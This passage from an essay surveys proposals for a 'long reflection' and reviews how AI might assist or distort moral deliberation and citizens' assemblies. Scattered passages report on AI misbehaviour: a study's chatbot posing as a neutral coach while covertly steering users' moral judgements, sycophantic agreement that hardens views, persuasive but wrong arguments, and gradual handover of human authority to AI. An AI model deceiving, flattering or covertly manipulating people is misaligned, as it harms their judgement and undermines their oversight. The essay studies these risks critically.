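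Ord wrote in 2026 that he had envisaged the period of reflection as coming before superintelligence. He was commenting on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy. Ord believed that MacAskill had envisaged the same order, which is hard to reconcile with some of what MacAskill said in 2018. Ord's reason was that nobody has to take the risk of building superintelligence. He thought that in an ideally managed world, people would instead develop many narrower and safer tools to help them think. He mentioned Wikipedia, the mathematical software Mathematica, and theorem provers, which construct or check proofs.

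Ord would therefore exclude one kind of AI and welcome others. His design doesn't meet any of the five degrees of exclusion that apply to an assembly, since people could consult AI over lunch, read briefings it had written and let it draft their conclusions. His examples also leave out a large range of systems between narrow tools and superintelligence. A theorem prover doesn't address whether the law owes AI systems anything. A chatbot that discusses ethics with millions of people is much less than superintelligence, but it is hardly a narrow tool. Someone who accepted Ord's timetable could fill the period with such chatbots or set up AI-free spaces within it.

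Ord's case for waiting also has support from people mainly concerned with technical safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, argues that developers have to move slowly to notice and solve safety problems, so a race prepares them to solve only the easiest ones. That is a reason to delay superintelligence even for someone who sees no value in moral philosophy. Unlike Ord's argument, though, it gives no reason to continue the delay once developers have solved the safety problems.

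### Why more time might not be enough

*The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) argues that "AI pause" and "long reflection" are both misleading names for what people need. A pause is meant to give developers time to make AI safe, but Dai thinks humans are not safe either and cannot yet be trusted to build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. Dai objects to "reflection" because it suggests that people have lacked only time to think.

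The post lists eight human flaws. People have no workable moral theory, because each of the main candidates has serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad. They also don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to get better at it. Much of morality in practice is a competition for status, in which careful thought earns little credit. People care a great deal about power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, yet they rarely mention this when they discuss how to make the future go well. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments can mislead them. They also underestimate how these problems interact, and so put too much faith in partial remedies, such as making AI obedient or making sure the right people win the race to build it.

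Dai chose these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with the help of AI. Philosophy is the clearest example. If an AI system offers to teach people to reason better about values, the people whose judgement is in doubt have to decide whether its lessons are any good. Arguments that impress them might be easier for an AI trained to satisfy them to produce than arguments that are right. Theorem provers avoid this problem because a computer can check every step of a proof, but nobody has built a checker for arguments about the good life. Extra centuries would not necessarily help either, because people who overrate their own wisdom may stop reflecting too early or use the time to elaborate a mistake.

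The limited hope comes from history, in which people seem to have made progress on these flaws over a very long time. *The Long (Self-)Correction* admits that the reasons for this progress are mysterious. The proposal is to preserve the conditions in which it happened and to give nobody the power to derail it permanently, while accepting that it may still fail.

One commenter thought the progress was easy to explain. Decent behaviour now requires less sacrifice, since a rich person in 2026 can pay for help that a noble in 1526 might have forced someone to give. It is also more rewarding, because cameras and mass audiences punish public figures who behave badly. If that is most of the explanation, then moral progress depended on wealth and technology, and a society that held technology back might end it. The explanation is too simple, because people campaigned against slavery while it was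 still very profitable. But anyone who wants to preserve the conditions for progress has to ask what they were.

Ord replied that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He also relies on the messy progress that people have made over three thousand years through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and would be wary of replacing it with anything more formal. He would add scientific work on what the future could contain and the drawbacks of each route to it. He is sympathetic to the list of flaws but not fully convinced by it. He said he was unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement, because people can be compared with computers at chess, but nobody has met a better philosopher to compare them with.

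The main remaining disagreement is about whether security or reflection should come first. Dai believes that humanity can be secure only once the self-correction is mostly finished, because even in a world safe from war and engineered plagues, people could settle on mistaken values or end the process early out of shared overconfidence. Either mistake could ruin the future just as a plague could. Ord would still deal with present dangers before reflecting. He expects the traps that arise during reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he concedes that "first remove all the traps, then reflect" is a simplification.

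Dai seems right that physical safety is not enough. But if people had to become wise before they could be safe, they would have no protected period in which to learn. Ord's optimism about slow traps also depends on excluding superintelligence. A persuasive ideology once took decades to spread through sermons and pamphlets, which gave its opponents time to answer. Machines that can argue with everyone at once could greatly shorten that time, even if they were not superintelligent.

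### Letting machines compete while people think

Ord's and Dai's proposals both require the world's powers to stop competing for the most important technology. Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, has proposed an arrangement that would let the competition continue. He distinguishes competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, from deliberation, in which people think about what they want, learn from one another and settle their disagreements. Competition changes people's values by rewarding whichever ones help them win, and Christiano fears that AI will speed this up.

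In his illustration, Alice and Bob disagree about what to do with the future. They could agree to stop competing until they have settled the matter, but the truce would have to cover economic development as well as fighting, since either could use the time to build an advantage. Or they could compete first and talk later, but years of struggle would change them both before they talked.

With aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably tries to do what its user wants, each of them could instead have an AI system earn money, defend their property and keep them safe while they spent their time thinking. Once Alice knew what she valued, her AI would use the resources it had accumulated to pursue it. If the systems protected their owners well enough, a bad year in the market would not affect what Alice came to believe. Christiano calls this "decoupling" deliberation from competition. He imagines many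 people continuing to live recognisable lives, changing slowly and raising children, while machines handle a world that has become too fast for people.

Decoupling almost reverses Ord's design, because powerful AI arrives early and makes the reflection possible. It doesn't call for AI-free deliberation, but people could keep AI out of their thinking for as long as they liked without losing ground to those who used it. It assumes that developers have already solved the problem of making AI do what its users want, whereas Ord's sequence would give them time to solve it.

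The arrangement breaks down when Alice and Bob talk to each other. They have to talk because each knows things the other doesn't and neither can resolve a disagreement alone. But each also gains if the other gives way. Alice can leave out inconvenient facts or play on Bob's fears, and he can do the same. Since the cleverer one will probably be the better manipulator, both have a reason to enhance their minds faster than they would like, or to rely on an AI adviser before they have grounds to trust it. This restarts the race between them, and the race now affects what they believe.

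Christiano concedes that aligned AI does not solve the problem, and he doubts that anyone can fully separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but they would learn nothing from each other and might meet again as adversaries. They could promise not to manipulate each other, but they would first have to agree on what counts as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues found that line hard to draw even for a fitness coach, and a whole society would have to draw it for millions of conversations.

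Bargaining causes a similar problem. While neither Alice nor Bob knows whose AI will win, both would gladly promise to treat the loser well. But if the AIs settle the contest in a year and Alice and Bob need twenty years of discussion, the winner will know the result before promising anything. Christiano suggests that they could make a minimal agreement early on, or avoid learning the result until they have made a better one. He describes such solutions as weird, and it is hard to imagine governments accepting the second.

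Successful decoupling would also have a drawback. At present, people who reason very badly tend to lose money and influence. If Bob's community kept its share of the world's resources however deluded it became, the only remedy would be to wait for it to recover. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 percent would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 percent to harder ones. Neither had much evidence, but even the lower guess is a large loss from a problem that both thought almost nobody was working on.

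### Would the world have to stand still?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would be dangerous. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that irreversible change is common and seldom comes from one dramatic decision. Many small choices, made by many people over a few decades, add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decided that most of the world should live in cities, for example, but it would be very hard to send everyone back to the land. Preventing change of this kind for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson says that any body with that much control would deserve the name "world government". He also cites an earlier critic, Felix Stocker, who published *Reflecting on the long reflection* in August 2020.

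His other fear is that the period would never end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. Ord's suggestion of a large supermajority, which would protect people from choosing too early, shows how this might happen. Suppose three-quarters of humanity had to approve any irreversible step, and 30 percent had come to prefer that static world. The other 70 percent could keep losing the vote indefinitely.

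In the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord calls Hanson's target a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over or the technology was proved safe. Only radical technologies and choices would wait, such as superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy. Even these could go ahead during the reflection if people found that the risk was low or unavoidable, or worked out a safer version.

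The reply shows that a long reflection need not freeze the world, but it does less to address gradual change. Contraception and the smartphone changed how people live and what they value, and a regulator watching for radical technologies might well have allowed both. If ordinary innovation continues for centuries, it will keep changing people's values whether or not anyone has argued for the changes. Ord can accept this, since he expects progress to be messy, but he then cannot claim that the values at the end would be the product of reflection alone.

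In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar objection in economic terms. They defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, and worry that a long reflection sounds liberal but would be illiberal in practice. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. To spend two centuries preparing for a change of that size, society would first have to block the growth. People could instead reflect while the economy grew, but liberal societies have been doing that for centuries, so Goldstein and Salib ask what the proposal would add.

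Ord answers both halves of this: he would let most growth continue and delay only a few technologies. But superintelligence could be the largest source of growth in history, and every government and company would know what it was giving up. Holding them all back for centuries would be a harder enforcement problem than any an assembly faces.

### Whether people think better without pressure

Other critics grant that a protected period might be possible but doubt that people would reason well in it. People have often suffered for their false beliefs. A tribe that misjudges where the herds will go ends up hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt. Practical work like this also gives people habits of careful thought that they can bring to moral questions. Without such pressures, beliefs might spread because they are enjoyable or help a group claim resources. The risk would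 be worse if growth had stopped, since one person could then get richer only if another became poorer. People would put their energy into dividing what already existed and use moral arguments mainly to show that they deserved more of it.

Dai, who favours delay, raised much the same worry in the exchange with Christiano. Dai suggested that the Enlightenment's standards of argument spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered, and that nobody knows how to maintain such standards without that threat.

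This argument combines growth and competition, which have different histories. People seem able to think well without much economic growth, since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates all lived in economies that barely grew by modern standards. But Confucius taught while rival states fought for supremacy, and Athens was at war for much of Socrates' life, so their example doesn't show that people think well when nothing threatens them. Still, competition mostly tests beliefs about how to win. Slave-owning empires defeated their neighbours for thousands of years without learning from their victories that slavery was wrong.

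Ord's version would keep most of the useful pressure, because firms could still fail and countries could still lose citizens to better-run neighbours. The objection applies more strongly to any plan that makes people's resources independent of how well they think, such as Christiano's decoupling. Christiano admits he finds the loss of competitive discipline a little frightening, and he has suggested keeping some safe forms of competition, such as letting states compete to be good places to live. MacAskill hopes migration would have a similar effect.

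### Whether someone could skip to the answer

Another objection is that anyone able to run a long reflection safely would already understand it well enough to make it short. An AI-run regime that blocked harmful influences and left helpful ones alone would need to know a good deal about how reflection ought to go. For example, a woman might complain that she has less say than her neighbours only because she hates posting on Facebook. If her complaint is reasonable, the regime could give her views extra weight. But if it made every correction of this sort, it would be steering people towards a conclusion that it could largely work out for itself, and their centuries of argument would contribute little. If it made none, the people who post most might determine the future.

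Ord's version avoids the dilemma in one respect because it has no such regime. People would protect the process themselves, with ordinary institutions and whatever tools they had. They would do it less well, but nobody could accuse them of knowing the answer in advance.

Protecting a process can also take much less knowledge than predicting its result. A court can dismiss a juror who took a bribe without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The Facebook complaint is harder to resolve, because whether it is fair to weigh people by how much they speak is itself a moral question that the reflection was supposed to settle. People can therefore protect a reflection from bribery, threats and outright lies without knowing what it will conclude, but they can't protect it in this way from every influence that someone might reasonably call unfair.

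Suppose, though, that a superintelligent system could do the whole reflection in an hour, with the equivalent of millions of years of human thought. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if its verdict were very different from what people believe. Forcing society to obey would be illiberal. If the system instead had to argue for its verdict in public like anyone else, it might fail to convince people, and its reflection would then have little effect. On the view that people ought to value whatever they would value after reflecting well, an accurate prediction of those values would be the right answer. But people could confirm its accuracy only by doing much of the reflecting themselves, so using the system would save less time than it first appears.

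### Viatopia

MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea, viatopia, which leaves open how long reflection should take. He describes it in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society can aim for viatopia without knowing where it should end up, just as people lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground and look around. His tentative list of conditions includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of options for the future, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

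Viatopia comes after superintelligence. MacAskill treats the long reflection as one form it might take, and adds that machines could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long in calendar time. Ord would keep superintelligence out until people knew whether they wanted it, whereas MacAskill starts from the fact that some of the world's largest companies are racing to build it, and he has come to worry that people will rely too little on AI advice. A wide range of options is one of his conditions for viatopia, but by the time it began, humanity would already have given up the option of not building superintelligence. That is a serious loss unless a pause was never achievable, in which case nothing was lost.

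MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib object to the threshold, imagining a small group with good morals who could seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20 percent chance of success, and if it succeeds it leads to a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. Keeping democracy is certain to lead to one worth 45 percent. The coup is worth only 10 percent in expectation, but it offers the only chance of reaching a viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure which choice is right under MacAskill's theory.

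He could reply that the definition describes a destination and does not tell anyone to gamble on reaching it. He also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so anyone who thinks a coup taints whatever follows can deny that a coup leads to a near-best future. Dai's doubts are harder to answer. Forethought's list of conditions includes people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, but superintelligence would arrive before anyone knew how to make people better at reflecting.

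## The case for using AI in reflection on values

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that society could go wrong by relying on AI advice too much or too little, and he guesses that too little is more likely. His reasons are that many people distrust AI, institutions change slowly, and rules on procurement and data privacy keep new tools out of government offices. If AI begins to improve very rapidly, officials could also face the most important choices while still getting used to the AI advisers that might have helped them.

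He grants that AI could damage people's thinking too. New information and ideas might arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. Whoever first obtained very persuasive AI could gain a great deal of power. AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims as well as true ones, leaving people unsure which systems to trust, and some of the new ideas might be wrong but spread very easily.

MacAskill offers no measurements to support his guess. Institutions and individuals could also fail in opposite ways at the same time. A parliament might ban AI from its committee rooms while its members let chatbots write their speeches at home. The parliament would then depend on AI without any official effort to check its advice.

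His remedies concern the quality of the advice as well as the amount. He suggests an independent agency that would rate models on whether they improve their users' beliefs and decisions, and penalise statements that are true but misleading. He also wants AI advisers with good character that would push back against selfish users, just as people would prefer a president to have principled advisers rather than yes-men. However, he expects companies to want models whose moral judgements are predictable and close to the status quo. Such a model could still check facts, but it would help least where the status quo is wrong, which is where reflection on values matters most.

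### Information

In March 2020 Donald Trump suggested that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, could be a "game changer" against COVID-19. Much of the interest in the drug came from Didier Raoult, a French scientist who said without qualification that it worked. As late as June 2026, he answered doubters in a television debate by saying that he was a doctor and a scientist and had sequenced the virus 24,000 times. *Power to the laypeople!* (Page, 2026) uses the hydroxychloroquine case to introduce an argument that AI will weaken experts' authority over everyone else.

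Sequencing determines a virus's genetic code, but testing whether a drug works requires comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not. Large trials that did this found no benefit for people in hospital. A viewer could have used a chatbot to learn the difference between sequencing and a drug trial before the debate ended.

Facts like these also affect which questions of value people ask. If a speaker tells the invented assembly that no current AI system can feel anything, members need to know whether that claim is established or disputed. Otherwise they may never discuss how the law should treat a being that might suffer.

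Weinberg wants AI to supply plain-language summaries of technical documents during a session, check facts in the discussion platform, and adjust the depth of explanations to each person's background. Assembly staff can do some of this overnight, but the discussion may have moved on by morning. Adjusted explanations could leave members working from different facts, but organisers could limit that risk by giving everyone the same claims and sources and varying only the wording.

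A chatbot is also an authority, and a member who cannot judge Raoult's claims cannot directly judge its answers either. She benefits only if she asks follow-up questions and reads the sources.

### Arguments that nobody in the room would make

A lottery represents common opinions better than rare ones. If one person in 100 holds a view, a random assembly of 100 people has about a 37 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. If one in 500 does, the chance is about 82 percent. Jains, whose religion forbids harming even insects, make up less than one in 500 people in most countries, but an assembly deciding which beings deserve legal protection could learn a lot from one.

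AI can argue for a view when no participant has made the case for it. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest that people might consult a model based on a philosopher they admire. They could "Ask Peter Singer", for example, who holds that an animal's suffering matters as much as a similar amount of human suffering. Researchers have already trained a model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Organisers can't invite a living philosopher for every view that might turn out to matter late in the deliberation.

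John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine them and supply the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. AI makes this easier. But Mill also thought people should hear an argument from someone who believes it and defends it in earnest, which a chatbot arguing on request does not do. A member of the group also has to ask AI for the opposing case, while a real opponent would make it uninvited. And AI works best for positions that someone has already written down, because a moral idea that nobody has had yet is not in its training text.

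### Advisers that help people understand themselves

People can hold two conflicting commitments for years without noticing. A member of the invented assembly might say on the first weekend that only beings able to suffer should have legal rights, and on the third that companies should keep theirs. If she gave a chatbot her notes and asked where they conflicted, it could point out these two remarks. She might then abandon one of them, or she might realise that she had been talking about two kinds of right. Some rights protect a being for its own sake, and the law grants others because they are useful, a distinction the whole assembly would need.

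Philosophers disagree about how such an adviser should work. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes one that resembles an "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but that starts from the user's own principles. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that it would strengthen people's autonomy and help them reach reflective equilibrium, in which their general principles fit their judgements about particular cases.

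Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that someone who enters their values into a machine and receives a recommendation does little of the thinking. They need not understand how the advice follows from their values, so without the machine they would decide as before. They might also become less willing to reconsider those values, because the advice would seem to come from a reliable source. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) lends some support to this objection, since people in its experiment followed the chatbot's moral advice even when it gave no argument.

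Lara's alternative, developed with Jan Deckers, is an assistant called SocrAI that mainly asks questions. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem. SocrAI looks for factual errors, vague concepts and faulty logic, explains what the main ethical theories imply, and asks the user to imagine how others involved think and feel. It could also warn users when their physical or mental state might impair their judgement. It would favour no moral position, and with practice the user should need it less. Lara admits that people will often find the questioning unpleasant and that only those who already want to examine their lives may put up with it. Because a lottery doesn't select for that desire, some of the people it picks may not tolerate the questioning.

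A questioner also may not be neutral. Giubilini and colleagues point out that prizing logical rigour can leave too little room for emotion in moral thinking. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) tested several personas for AI moral assistants and found the Socratic one strong on reasoning but weak on emotional attunement. Questions can also conceal an aim. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while steering each person's rating of an immoral act in a direction chosen beforehand, partly through questions and comparisons. To the user, that conversation might look much like one with SocrAI.

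Giubilini and colleagues propose a different design, called iSAGE. It would learn from a person's own writings, messages and past choices, because people often discover what they value by looking at what they have done. In their example, Alex cares about her family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE could follow her calendar and email and point out that she is visiting home less often and now seems to put her career ahead of her family. Alex could then decide whether she wanted to become that kind of person. Nobody has yet built or tested iSAGE.

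But behaviour is an uncertain guide to values. Alex may have taken the job because her rent went up, in which case her calendar shows what she could afford rather than what she cares about. Giubilini and colleagues worry that an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up the cause. They also worry that people might attend only to the parts of their lives that software can measure, or lose confidence in their own account of themselves, and that a forecast of someone's future values might come true because the person believed it. That last danger is greatest if people partly create their values by choosing, as some philosophers think, because believing the forecast would then help create the values it predicted.

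Other critics doubt that good advice makes people better. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that people's motivation improves when something inspires them to act morally, not when a machine merely tells them how to act. Voinea also worked on iSAGE. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that an adviser built on the user's principles has a problem if those principles are unacceptable, and that people improve only by seeing good moral reasoning set out. These objections matter most for an adviser that someone uses for years. An assembly member who wants to know whether her notes contradict each other needs much less from AI, and can check the answer by rereading her notes.

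### Two plans for public deliberation

Work on moral advisers concerns one person at a time. José Ramón Enríquez, Jiaxin Pei and Alex Pentland extend the case to whole populations in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). They start from the obstacles to deliberating online. People get more information than they can handle, favour evidence for what they already believe, and overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Most platforms make matters worse by rewarding outrage and letting a few loud users dominate.

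Enríquez and colleagues want AI to translate, summarise, keep discussion civil, suggest neglected questions and show people how opinion is actually distributed. They would also use AI reflectors, chatbots that ask questions to help people examine their own views without arguing for a side. They distinguish using AI to find agreement among statements people have written from using it to write the agreed statement, which risks replacing deliberation. They share Lazar and Manuali's view that language models should be kept at arm's length from formal decisions.

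The paper's safeguards mostly concern design. People should check whatever AI generates and see several options, because a single recommendation would anchor their thinking. AI help should be optional and take some effort to use, so that people don't slide into accepting a ready-made conclusion. To guard against flattery, developers should judge their systems by the quality of the deliberation, not by user satisfaction. In experiments the paper cites, chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants thought the chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and the one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally slanted.

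Weinberg's plan puts more weight on institutions. AI would let tens of thousands of people take part and would make it easier for disabled people and speakers of minority languages to join in. Fort Collins, Colorado, has already used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. A common complaint about public consultations is that nobody can tell which recommendations the government adopted and which it dropped. Organisers and independent auditors could use AI to trace this afterwards.

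In return, Weinberg would require that participants be able to correct AI summaries before officials see them. Independent testers would check that a summarising tool preserves dissenting and unusual contributions about as well as human summarisers, and a tool that failed could not be used in public deliberation. Public bodies would hire people able to audit the software, and would renew a supplier's contract only after a real audit. The data would stay under the jurisdiction of the democracy that collected it.

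Weinberg says that public institutions are far from having the staff, rules or auditing skill to do this. By Weinberg's own reasoning, then, a town that cannot test a summarising tool has a reason not to use it until it can. Enríquez and colleagues also concede that the evidence shows parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, not that they work reliably everywhere.

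Enríquez and colleagues also write that the choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed for engagement, rather than between AI and no AI. That may be true of a national argument conducted on social media, but 100 people in a building can do without AI. Enríquez and colleagues themselves call in-person deliberation the gold standard, and their main objection is that it cannot reach a whole population.

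### The comparison with unaided people

Weinberg's test for summaries is sensible because it compares AI with what people actually do. People's deliberation can be distorted without AI too. Lara notes that those who would let machines make moral decisions point to human selfishness, favouritism towards one's own group, and fatigue from deliberating too long. If members settle a recommendation at five o'clock on the last Sunday, fatigue may have influenced it.

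Enríquez and colleagues describe a less familiar error, correlation neglect, in which people treat sources that depend on one another as if they were independent. Suppose three speakers tell the assembly that most people would resent legal rights for AI, and all three rely on the same survey. Members may think they have heard three pieces of evidence when they have heard one. AI could trace the claims to their common source in seconds. But a member who asked three chatbots trained on similar text might make the same error with more confidence.

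Neither AI nor unaided deliberation is better in every respect. Models do not get tired, and they can explain a document at midnight to someone who works shifts. But Enríquez and colleagues cite findings that models lean towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also cite work in which AI summaries lost minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. The views of people in Macy and colleagues' experiments also depended heavily on who had spoken first, so unaided groups share the problem with order.

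Most assemblies already help their members deliberate. Organisers pay facilitators to draw out quiet members, commission balanced briefings and schedule breaks. AI therefore has to do better than these measures, or match them for less money. That is easiest where there would otherwise be no facilitator, as in a deliberation among 10,000 people spread across a country.

### Where advice becomes handing over

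If AI advice became better than human judgement, some people would ask why humans should go on making decisions. Leaders of the largest AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

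Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had just published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay of personal views adapted from a Harvard lecture. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that Ball told the audience much of the industry expects AI to take over running companies and governments because people think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged the audience to use AI to expand their own abilities instead, but admitted that he could be wrong.

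Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. In a 2024 essay, for example, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on a basis derived from human values. Such systems would be judging a question of value. But Amodei had also said that people should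 stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

The argument from self-driving cars does not apply to reflection on values, because we can judge a car's safety by counting crashes but have no comparable test for values. A good record in medicine or engineering would show that an AI system was capable, but not that its values were right.

Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes but less clear in between, because a public body can hand over a large decision as a series of small tasks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, separates three roles for AI that help to locate the line: advising people, drafting messages for them to review, and acting on their behalf. An assembly that consults AI about legal rights is taking advice, while one that lets AI cast its votes has handed over the decision. If AI drafts a recommendation and members review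 it, whether they have handed over the decision depends on how thorough their review is.

People may be poor judges of how much an AI has influenced their conclusions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for, and it made the best honest case it could. The specialists went along with it 86 percent of the time. Afterwards, more than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's points, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all.

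The agent argued honestly, so this was not manipulation, but a coin toss decided most of the analysis. Assembly members might resist more, since people probably care more about who deserves rights than about which of two sound statistical methods to use. But the specialists were working in their own field, and if they could not tell how much of the analysis they had handed over to the agent, a member who says she made up her own mind may be sincere but mistaken.

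In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that people who use AI agents already let them make some decisions, and that the companies rejecting a handover have no worked-out alternative. Competition could lead people to hand over many more decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which humans lose influence through many separate choices to replace them with cheaper or better AI, and anyone who refuses loses ground to competitors. A citizens' assembly has no rival, so its members can argue slowly and write their own text. But a government negotiating against another that lets AI decide in minutes may not feel able to wait four weekends for an answer.

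## Proposals to admit AI at some stages and exclude it at others

An assembly can let AI translate a speech without letting it write the recommendations. Many people who run assemblies therefore see deciding which tasks AI should do, and when, as a design choice. Chwalisz and colleagues take this view in their July 2026 paper for DemocracyNext. They do not propose AI-free assemblies, but someone who did could use much of their case for limiting AI.

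### Deliberation as exercise

Chwalisz and colleagues argue that an assembly, besides producing a recommendation, gives its members practice in listening, giving reasons and settling disagreements. They call these abilities "deliberative muscles" because people keep them by using them. They list seven and describe how automation could weaken each.

- **Self-reflection** suffers if software infers a member's position from their age, job or past statements, since the member never has to examine it.
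- **Reasoning** suffers if AI weighs the competing claims and leaves members a conclusion to read.
- **Dialogue** suffers if AI turns a member's rough note into a polished argument for them to present as their own.
- **Vulnerability** means sharing feelings and sitting through conflict. Some online forums use AI to soften harsh language before it reaches the other person, which spares people the discomfort they might have learned to handle.
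- **Collaboration** suffers if AI sorts the group's ideas into themes. One facilitator told the researchers that this sorting is "the heart of the process".
- **Imagination** suffers if members ask a model what the future could look like and then discuss only its answer.
- **Facilitation** suffers if an AI moderator decides who speaks and for how long, because fewer people then learn to guide a difficult conversation.

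DemocracyNext uses a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer to tell harmful tools from helpful ones. An abacus complements its user's ability, because someone who has trained on one can still do arithmetic without it. A tool competes with an ability if the ability declines once the tool is taken away. The paper's test for any technology is therefore whether participants, facilitators and institutions are more capable at the end of the process than at the start.

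By this test, translation and captioning take almost nothing away from members. A first summary deprives them of some practice but may still be worthwhile if they go on to question and revise it. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages, and each member received a facilitator-checked summary in their own language. Handing AI the work of facilitating or making sense of a discussion removes the activity that the assembly exists to provide. The test applies to people too, since a professional facilitator who does all the guiding also leaves members no better at guiding a discussion.

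The evidence on loss of skill is thin, and the paper admits that it relies mostly on reasoning about whether a tool is likely to build or weaken skills. It cites an experiment in which people who used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once it was removed. Ten minutes seems too short for a skill to decline, so perhaps people tried less hard after having help. There is some evidence in the other direction. *Agora* (2026) tested a tool that uses AI and real people's voices to teach students to find consensus. In a randomised trial with 44 students, the full version improved students' ratings of their own perspective-taking, and their written consensus statements better acknowledged other perspectives. The tool would pass Krakauer's test if the students could still do this later without it. Several of the paper's favourable examples come from Dembrane, a company whose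 chief executive is one of the paper's four authors.

A harder problem is that assemblies reach few people. Organisers have run just over 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. Even with 100 members each, that would be about 100,000 people, too few to change the civic skills of a country. DemocracyNext wants many more assemblies, but they are slow and expensive, which is why organisers turn to AI. Limiting AI to protect every skill of every member may therefore mean that fewer people take part.

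The test also leaves out those outside the assembly. According to the paper, there is no single answer to whether an assembly should accept a tool that yields a measurably better recommendation, one that members understand but could not have produced. If the recommendation determines whether the law protects a being that can suffer, that being has little reason to care how much the members learned.

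### Eleven uses of AI

Sammy McKinney, who also co-wrote the paper, had earlier mapped eleven uses of AI over the course of an assembly. He asked whether each would help or harm four democratic qualities and two practical ones: inclusiveness, popular control, considered judgement and transparency, then efficiency and the ability to grow. He also interviewed four practitioners, three of whom had worked on the Global Assembly, a worldwide deliberation on the climate.

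| Stage | Use of AI | Benefit | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Translating | Faster and cheaper, with less reliance on English | Worse in languages with little training text |
| Planning | Grouping the public's suggestions | More people help set the agenda | Richer and better-educated people tend to take part more |
| Learning | Simplifying and summarising materials | More members can follow them | Bias and invented facts |
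| Learning | Suggesting questions for experts | Members challenge speakers more | Members may stop thinking of their own |
| Learning | Answering members' questions on demand | Help when no expert is present | Errors and slant affect what members believe |
| Discussion | Facilitating | Many more groups can meet | Misses tone, distress and inequality |
| Discussion | Measuring the quality of discussion | Facilitators can step in early | None specific to this use |
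| Discussion | Playing devil's advocate | Tests an easy consensus | May push a particular view |
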